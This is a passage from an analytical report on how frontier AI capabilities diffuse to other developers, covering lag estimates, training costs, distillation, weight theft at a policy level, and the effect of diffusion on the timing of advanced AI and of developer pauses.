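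The ranking partly reflects how Cottier chose his cases. He required at least 10²³ FLOP, which excluded any developer that matched GPT-3 with much less compute. That probably made little difference in 2022, when even the improved recipe needed about 10²³ FLOP. But a study of today's followers that used the same kind of filter would miss the most efficient ones.

Neither headline lag mainly reflects cost. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, and a company of Meta's size could have paid for GPT-3 in 2020. In Cottier's account, DeepMind and Google were slow because they hadn't realised how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. He guesses that GPT-3 sped up their work on larger models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. The publicity around GPT-3 helped followers in general more than free compute or open-source software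 did.

A follower's lag is therefore roughly the time before it decides to try or the time until it can afford the run, whichever is longer, plus the time it takes to build the model. Meta took 78 days to build OPT-175B, including 33 days of training, but frontier runs now last longer, so six months is a safer estimate. Allowing for falling chip prices, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford the run after 10 months if r is 10 and after 18 months if r is 3. If it has decided to try by then, adding six months to build the model gives a lag of 16 to 24 months. A rival as rich as the leader can afford the run immediately. Because developers no longer need persuading that large models are worth building, most of the uncertainty in the rival's lag is in how long it takes to learn the leader's method or work it out.

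### Publication, replication, leaks and theft

Cottier's *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) defines a diffusion mechanism as the last step by which someone obtains something another developer already had, such as a model, dataset, piece of code or idea.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The developer releases the model, code, data or method | BLOOM, a 2022 model whose weights anyone could download |
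| Replication | A follower trains a model of the same design to nearly the same scores | OPT-175B |
| Incremental research | A follower changes the method a little and gets a similar or better model | Gopher |
| Leak | Someone with access passes the thing on without permission | Meta's LLaMA |
| Theft | An outsider breaks in and copies it | None known among the models studied |

Before OPT-175B was released, developers got GPT-3-like models mainly through incremental research. Cottier found nine models produced this way, none with widely available weights. Developers had little reason to copy GPT-3 exactly when a larger model, or one for another language, would attract more attention and be more useful. After OPT-175B, publication became the main way to get a GPT-3-like model. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible for OPT-175B's weights, compared with a total of 73 people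 in the core teams he had counted.

Followers can also benefit from smaller releases when the model itself stays closed. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, free software for training across many chips, helped produce OPT-175B, BLOOM and EleutherAI's model. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, but his estimates of the savings are modest. He estimates that published training settings saved someone replicating GPT-3 about 8% of the compute, and that EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner, but Meta only two weeks sooner, if OpenAI had released its training code.

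Secrecy doesn't help a leading developer if another has the same idea independently. Cottier thought independent discovery played little part in GPT-3's case, but he estimated that another developer would have had the same idea within only about six months if OpenAI had published nothing.

Leaks and theft are harder to forecast. Cottier knew of no leak of a GPT-3-like model. However, Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern* reports that LLaMA, which Meta had meant for approved researchers, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent in 2023. RAND explains that weights are an obvious target for thieves because they are the product of everything a developer has invested in data, algorithms and compute. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none happened, since a successful thief might leave no trace. A leak or theft can give other developers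 a model almost as soon as it exists, but it does much less to shorten the time before they can train one themselves.

### How the 2022 predictions have turned out

Cottier gave a 70% chance that the top three language model developers would become more secretive, and they have. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none in its 2023 report on GPT-4. As a result, other developers now get improvements mainly through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change employers.

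He also expected models about as good as GPT-3 to spread faster as hardware got cheaper and tools improved. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) traces this trend using benchmark results for more than 5,000 models, and reports that abilities once limited to frontier systems are now available in models small enough for consumer devices. He predicted with 70% confidence that for five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier and deliberately share what it had. That has held so far, more because of Chinese companies than Meta, the candidate he named.

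Two of his judgements look worse. He thought later frontier models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3. Those models cost far more than GPT-3, but other developers have generally matched them in less than 23 months. He also estimated that the compute for the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost only 20% as much as developing the model. He revised that view within months, and by 2025 OpenAI was using about as much compute to serve customers as for research.

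### Costs that don't fall with the formula

In the formula, the whole cost of a run falls by h × r each year. This was nearly true in 2022, because compute cost far more than everything else. But as compute for a given capability gets cheaper, the other costs become a larger share of the total, and expertise could replace compute as the main obstacle.

The raw text for GPT-3 cost only about $660,000 because most of it came from the public web, but data is no longer that cheap. If a follower needed $5 million of expert-written problems to match a $100 million training run, and the price of those problems didn't change, its total cost would never fall below $5 million, however fast algorithms improved. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the access effect could be weaker if good data were concentrated in one company, but add that better algorithms also reduce the amount of data a developer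 needs.

Tacit knowledge, which engineers have but don't write down, is a similar problem. It includes how to keep thousands of chips working together and how to tell that a run is going wrong before it has wasted a month. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues warn that enough compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Leaders can also hire more of the people who make algorithmic advances, and some design their own chips, so r and h may both be lower for followers than for leaders.

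Reinforcement learning requires additional compute that was negligible for GPT-3. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate an attempt of 10,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for one of a million tokens. Ten million of the longer attempts take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several times the compute used to train GPT-3, not counting the compute for updating the model. Each of these operations also costs roughly twice as much as one in pre-training, because the chips run less efficiently.

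Most measured values of r come from pre-training or benchmark scores, so they are a poor guide to how fast reinforcement learning gets cheaper. Suppose a $100 million run is split evenly between pre-training, whose cost falls tenfold a year, and reinforcement learning, whose cost falls threefold a year. The total takes 3.6 years to fall to $1 million, almost all of it for reinforcement learning. It would take 2 years if both costs fell tenfold a year. A follower's costs would fall faster than in this example if it trained on a stronger model's outputs, which could let it avoid many of the reinforcement learning attempts.

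## Checking the estimate against observed gaps between developers

The cost formula predicts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget will be 16 to 24 months behind. Analysts measured much shorter gaps in 2025 and 2026, mostly between 4 and 10 months. Followers are faster than the formula predicts, partly because they start their own training runs without waiting for a leader's release. But several of the published gaps are also too short because of how analysts measure them.

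### Open-weight models behind closed ones

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's composite benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI measured each day's gap as the time since the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model as of that day.

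Counting only significant gaps shortens the measured lag. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November 2025, so the frontier had passed Kimi's level between five and eight months earlier.

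The difference in scores, which averaged 8 points, gives another estimate. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate than four of how long an open model takes to match a closed one. The lenient test also makes Epoch AI's earlier estimate, three months for January 2023 to October 2025, too short.

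Some analysts measure the gap only on the day a follower releases a model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the date a closed model first scored as high. By this measure, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was 3.4 months behind. The gap is smallest on release day and grows until the next release, so if followers release a leading model every three months, the average gap is about a month and a half longer than on release day. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

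### Chinese models behind American ones

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Because the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, this comparison and the previous one largely cover the same developers.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Its method is similar to that of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but it estimates the difficulty of each task instead of each benchmark. CAISI fitted its model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, then compared DeepSeek's capability with the American trend. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about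 12 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a much smaller gap, based on an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the public benchmark LiveBench in September, within 3% of Anthropic's best score of 83.4. But the difference in scores can't be converted into a time lag without knowing how long the leaders took to gain those last points, and only three of the top 15 models on the list were Chinese.

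### Cyber skills and consumer hardware

The gap also depends on the skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the main network attack. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI.

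Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. Memory is the main limit on the size of these models. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least 44 such cards. A model that runs on a home computer is therefore much smaller than the leading open-weight model, although anyone can download both.

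| Comparison | Lag in months | Period or model |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind closed, ECI | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | January–May 2026 |
| Chinese models behind American, ECI | 7 on average, range 4–14 | Since 2023 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, CAISI | 8 | April 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed in cyber skills, AISI | 4–7 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed in cyber skills, Epoch AI | 6–7 | GLM-5.3, October 2026 |
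| Models for one consumer graphics card behind the frontier | 12 or less | August 2025 |

### Why the true gap is probably longer

Public benchmarks make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, using about 110 measurements of the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model passing it. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Few benchmarks cover every model, so the analysts had to judge each time whether the tested model was plausibly the first to pass the score.

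DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two with unpublished questions. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, where both models got nearly everything right. But on CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

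Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control of the target program, but the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

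Unreleased models add to the gap. Epoch AI can only score models that outsiders have tested, and leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable ones. The gap between the dates on which two developers first have a capability is

true gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay,

where each delay runs from having the capability to releasing it. If the public gap is seven months, the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the true gap is ten months. Outsiders rarely know either delay. The leader's is probably longer on average, since a follower gains attention by releasing quickly and a leader can use a strong model internally first. For the best general-purpose Chinese models, a true gap of 8 to 12 months is a reasonable estimate.

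These gaps can also be used to check the catch-up rate in the cost formula. Suppose a follower starts its project early enough that building the model adds no delay. To close a tenfold difference in budget in 8 months, costs would have to fall 32-fold a year. Chips improve 1.49-fold a year, so better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of 21. Closing the difference in 4 months would require a factor of about 670 from methods, far above any credible estimate. If the true gap is 12 months, the factor is only 7. The longer gaps therefore fit the measured rates of catch-up progress, but the four-month gap fits only if the follower's budget is more than a tenth of the leader's.

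### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, is the best-documented example of a follower training cheaply. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" lists 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules.

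| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |

The figures are plausible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the pre-training hours, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about a third of the chip's peak 16-bit speed. The peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic.

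But $5.6 million covers only the final run, not the work needed to become able to do it. According to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have been about $60 million at $30,000 each. If the whole project took three times the compute of the final run, as Cottier roughly assumed for GPT-3, the compute alone cost about $17 million.

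DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the ECI, against 126 for the original GPT-4, with less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The models came out 21 months apart, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell at least 2.8-fold a year. This is a lower bound because DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4.

DeepSeek-V3 showed that a company without the newest chips could train a model near the frontier, and that many companies had the resources for the final training run. Far fewer have trained such a model because, as with GPT-3, a follower still needs expertise and spare compute for experiments.

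Its budget is also a poor guide to costs today, because post-training took only 0.2% of the hours. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites this estimate in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

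### Models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Another way to measure access is to count the models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. GPT-4 was the first to pass that level, in 2023, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025, though many of the compute estimates are rough. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Alibaba.

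Far fewer models, Grok 4 among them, are known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 such models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (90% intervals). Rapid growth in these counts isn't surprising, because at DeepSeek's speed and rental price a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million and one of 10²⁶ about $160 million. The number of capable developers will grow more slowly than either forecast, since both count models and one developer can add several in a year.

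The counts are a poor measure of who is close to the frontier. In the data behind Epoch AI's lag estimate, GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though that compute figure is speculative and could be off by a factor of 30. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5 and below 10²⁵ FLOP. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the capable models that followers train.

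### How much of the catching up is distillation?

"Distillation" originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that it now usually means training on a stronger model's answers, which a developer can collect through an ordinary API.

Small amounts of such data can be useful. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

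The alleged campaigns are far larger. Anthropic said in February that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek-V3 trained on. That is far too little to replace pre-training but a lot for post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model works.

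On 8 September the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and the advisory lists the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

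China replied the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said American companies distil Chinese models extensively. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Neither reply gives evidence about how much the companies gained from American models.

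A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

An American developer's account supports the smaller role for distillation. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says that his company, Zyphra, also distils, mainly because it's cheaper than paying human experts for data. In his view, distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The starting point still matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing from it. A good starting point could save a follower a large share of its reinforcement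 learning compute.

Distillation might also explain some of the uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason for Kimi's weak cyber scores. American companies may block so many requests for working attacks that a follower has few good answers to copy. But Moonshot may simply have trained less on such tasks.

The best guess is that distillation shortens the lag by a few months and that Chinese developers would still be within about a year and a half of the frontier without it. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data. A successful crackdown on distillation would be a rougher test. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"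 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. But he cites chip export controls as well as the crackdown, so a wider gap wouldn't show which was responsible.

Developers who lost access to American models could also distil from other models. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert points out that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers and may be easier to distil from. Developers anywhere can use them without an account that a provider could ban.

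### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would give a follower more than distillation does. Besides running and modifying the model, someone with the weights can read its full output probabilities, which makes distillation in the original sense possible. At 4 bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which could be copied in about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Limiting outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed would extend the copying to 13 days and give defenders time to notice.

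RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to exploiting flaws in the software that serves the model. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood warned that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were becoming more aggressive and that the methods tend to escalate.

Stealing knowledge of how to train models may help a follower for longer than stealing a model, because the knowledge can make every later training run cheaper, while a stolen model starts going out of date at once. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

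### Training over the internet

A follower without a data centre could try to combine chips in many places. Normally the chips in a training run exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast links. In decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes.

The company Prime Intellect used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, at sites on three continents. The sites exchanged updates once every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these changes cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The run used 1 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

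In March 2026 a group of contributors finished Covenant-72B, then the largest decentralised training run. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using some 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and a thousandth of Grok 4's. Between an earlier record run and this one, the compute used in the largest decentralised run grew about fivefold a year. Training compute at the frontier grew roughly as fast, so decentralised training wasn't catching up, though two runs are thin evidence for a trend.

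Reinforcement learning may suit scattered machines better, because each one can generate attempts for a long time without contacting the others. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. Every machine that generates attempts still needs enough memory to hold the model, which excludes most home computers for models near the frontier.

### Who can download a model and who can train one

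Use of Chinese open-weight models has grown faster than the number of companies able to build them. Researchers at MIT and the model-hosting site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, ahead of American developers at 15.8%. Downloads don't measure how much work people do with a model. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), practically no one used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

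Price is the main attraction of open-weight models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one software executive said their use had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive. A full-length attempt at AISI's network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

None of these users needs to know how to train such a model, and the Chinese companies that know how have few resources by American standards. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, according to Qian, and Chinese labs paid about an eighth of American salaries.

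Downloadable models could also become scarcer while the ability to train them keeps spreading. Alibaba has given away many of its models, but it offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max used three times as much compute as Alibaba's largest open-weight models of 2025. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai also offered their best models only through their own servers, the measured lag of open-weight models would start growing at once, even though the companies would be as close to the frontier as before.

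## Judging whether wider access brings the date forward

The date when advanced AI first arrives depends only on the fastest developer. If ten more companies learn to train last year's best model, the date stays the same unless one of them overtakes the leader or the leader changes its pace in response. Followers could speed up the leader by publishing useful methods or competing harder, or slow it down by taking chips or customers from it.

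### Research that the leader can reuse

With more developers, more people are looking for better methods, and the leading developers can copy whatever the others publish. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged its advances and Meta looked to learn from them, according to MarketBeat (2025).

How much this helps depends on whether people or chips limit research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that chips do:

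dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute available for experiments, λ says how much extra experiments help, and β says how quickly new ideas get harder to find. On this assumption, a thousand extra researchers with few chips add almost nothing. An appendix to the paper adds researchers' labour as a second input, and then they do matter.

Nobody has measured how much of a leader's progress comes from followers, but we can estimate how much different shares would matter. Suppose the leader's training compute grows 5-fold a year, its methods improve 4-fold a year, and the target is three years away. If a tenth of the improvement in methods (on a logarithmic scale) came from followers, losing it would delay the target by less than two months. If a third did, the delay would be nearly seven months. The smaller share seems more likely, because followers can't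 easily discover methods that help only at the largest scale. Leaders can also use their best unreleased models for research, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and followers don't benefit until the results spread.

### How leaders responded to DeepSeek and Gemini

Investors first took R1 to mean that AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). But the big buyers kept spending. Days before the crash, Meta had announced that it would invest up to $65 billion in 2025, compared with capital spending of $39.2 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), and it stood by the plan. Microsoft defended its $80 billion budget, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that cheaper AI would increase demand, according to Bizcommunity's *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend AI spending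 after DeepSeek stuns tech world*. Because Meta made its plan before the crash, this is evidence that DeepSeek didn't reduce spending, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek increased spending.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to "pull up some releases" but otherwise continue with the existing research roadmap, according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. An earlier release gives the public a capability sooner but doesn't change when the company first has it.

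A stronger rival had a similar effect that November. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, but it had been building the model for many months and outside testers had already used it for several weeks (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). To free resources, Altman told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). An Automated Coder (AC) would be an autonomous agent, so competition for ChatGPT's users may have slowed OpenAI's progress toward one.

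Competition probably raises spending over the longer run. Zuckerberg called heavy investment a "strategic advantage" in the same week that investors were doubting it. But if rivalry makes training compute grow 5-fold a year instead of 4-fold, a target three years away arrives only about three months sooner. Most of that rivalry is also between frontier developers, which would compete with each other even if no follower could train a good model.

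### Chips and revenue

Spreading chips over many developers shrinks the largest possible training run. At the end of 2025, a single lab with all the computing power of the five leading American labs would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. At 5-fold growth a year, dividing chips among the leaders therefore sets the largest possible run back by about nine months, though a monopolist might not have bought so many chips. Diffusion to followers sets it back much less, because they have few chips.

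Cheap copies could do more to slow progress by cutting the revenue that pays for the next model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes a marketplace in which the use of closed models varies with their price and ability relative to open ones, so open models compete for customers. But Taboga finds that in the eighteen months after R1's release, the use of closed models kept growing alongside the use of open and Chinese ones, and demand for AI chips didn't fall.

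The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 seems to have hurt other followers most. Zhipu's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's 17%, compared with 4.6% for Nvidia's. Other news also moved markets at the time, including a re-escalation of the war between the US and Iran, so the falls don't measure Kimi's effect alone. But Taboga's explanation is plausible. Large American companies also have distribution, established products and the capacity to serve customers, whereas Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand.

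If followers eventually held down the leaders' revenue growth, the delay could be long. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the time horizon grows in proportion to research compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving compute growth on that scale, from 5-fold a year to about 2.2-fold, would double the horizon's doubling time. In the earlier example, where an AC needs a horizon of one working year, the date would move from mid-2029 to mid-2032. This result depends on their assumption that AI researchers can't make up for missing chips.

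### Competition and caution

Competition could also bring the date forward by making developers less willing to stop. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

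The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises a delay mainly in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it will wait for a strong safety argument, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. In other cases, the policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. The first promise depends on diffusion, because Anthropic would pause for less time if its lead were shorter.

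Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this pressure with a model in which three labs race from an AC to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The labs take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 under a rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without a prize for arriving early, a lab would accept that delay for a reduction of just 0.0075.

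However, Gan took the 18 months as an input from an AI Futures Project scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that pace. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that the race will happen.

Wider access does not always speed up progress in the model either. If adding labs leaves the industry's total hazard at a given research share unchanged, each lab devotes more of its compute to research. If every lab adds its own hazard, each may devote less. If all labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, but real open releases come later and are incomplete.

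Without a deliberate slowdown, then, diffusion probably moves the first arrival by a few months at most, and slightly more likely earlier than later.

### If only the leader pauses

Suppose the leader is R months from the target and pauses for P months. A follower is L months behind, measured in the leader's progress, and moves s times as fast as the leader did. The follower arrives after (R + L)/s months, so the first arrival moves back by at most

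delay = min(P, (R + L)/s − R),

provided the follower wasn't going to win anyway. If both move at the same pace, s is 1 and the delay is simply the smaller of P and L. The table assumes that the leader is 12 months from the target and the follower is 8 months behind.

| Follower's speed (s) | Follower arrives after | Delay from a 6-month pause | From a 12-month pause | From a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
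| 0.5 | 40 months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 27 months | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 1 | 20 months | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 16 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 13 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A follower that depends on the leader's outputs may keep up its pace only until it matches the leader's last model. If it then continues alone at half speed, it arrives after 8 + 12/0.5 = 32 months. In that case, a 12-month pause delays the date by the full 12 months, and a 24-month pause delays it by 20. If the follower can't advance at all without a stronger model to copy, any pause delays the date by its full length. Even a follower that doesn't distil will probably slow down once it matches the leader's last model, because it has to find new methods instead of catching up with known ones.

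Theft has the opposite effect. If the follower steals the leader's model and training methods on the first day of the pause, L falls to about zero, and a follower with equal resources removes the whole delay. The war games that accompany AI 2027 start from a similar position, with China close behind and using a stolen copy of the leading model.

The delay can also be shorter than P because compute keeps accumulating during a pause. In Gan's model, chips double every six months, and halving the share used for capability research lengthens the 18 months only to 22. The same equations imply that a 12-month pause at the start of the period delays its end by about 5 months, while the same pause just before the end delays it by the full 12. If a pause also stopped companies from installing chips, the delay would be closer to P.

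Among frontier developers L can be very small. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, and if that gap is typical, a year-long pause by one company would delay the first arrival by a month or two. If every American frontier developer paused, the best Chinese developers would limit the delay to 8 to 12 months if they kept up the same pace. They have far fewer chips, so the delay might be longer in practice. Diffusion matters most here, because shortening the Chinese lag from 12 months to 4 would take 8 months off the longest delay an American pause could achieve.

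### If several developers pause together

If several developers move at the same pace, the delay is the smallest value of L + P among them, where L is a developer's lag and P is the length of its pause. If they all pause for P months, the date moves back by P months. If one doesn't pause, the delay can be no longer than that developer's lag.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which joint action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario depends on what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown". Gan notes that the accord six leading AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

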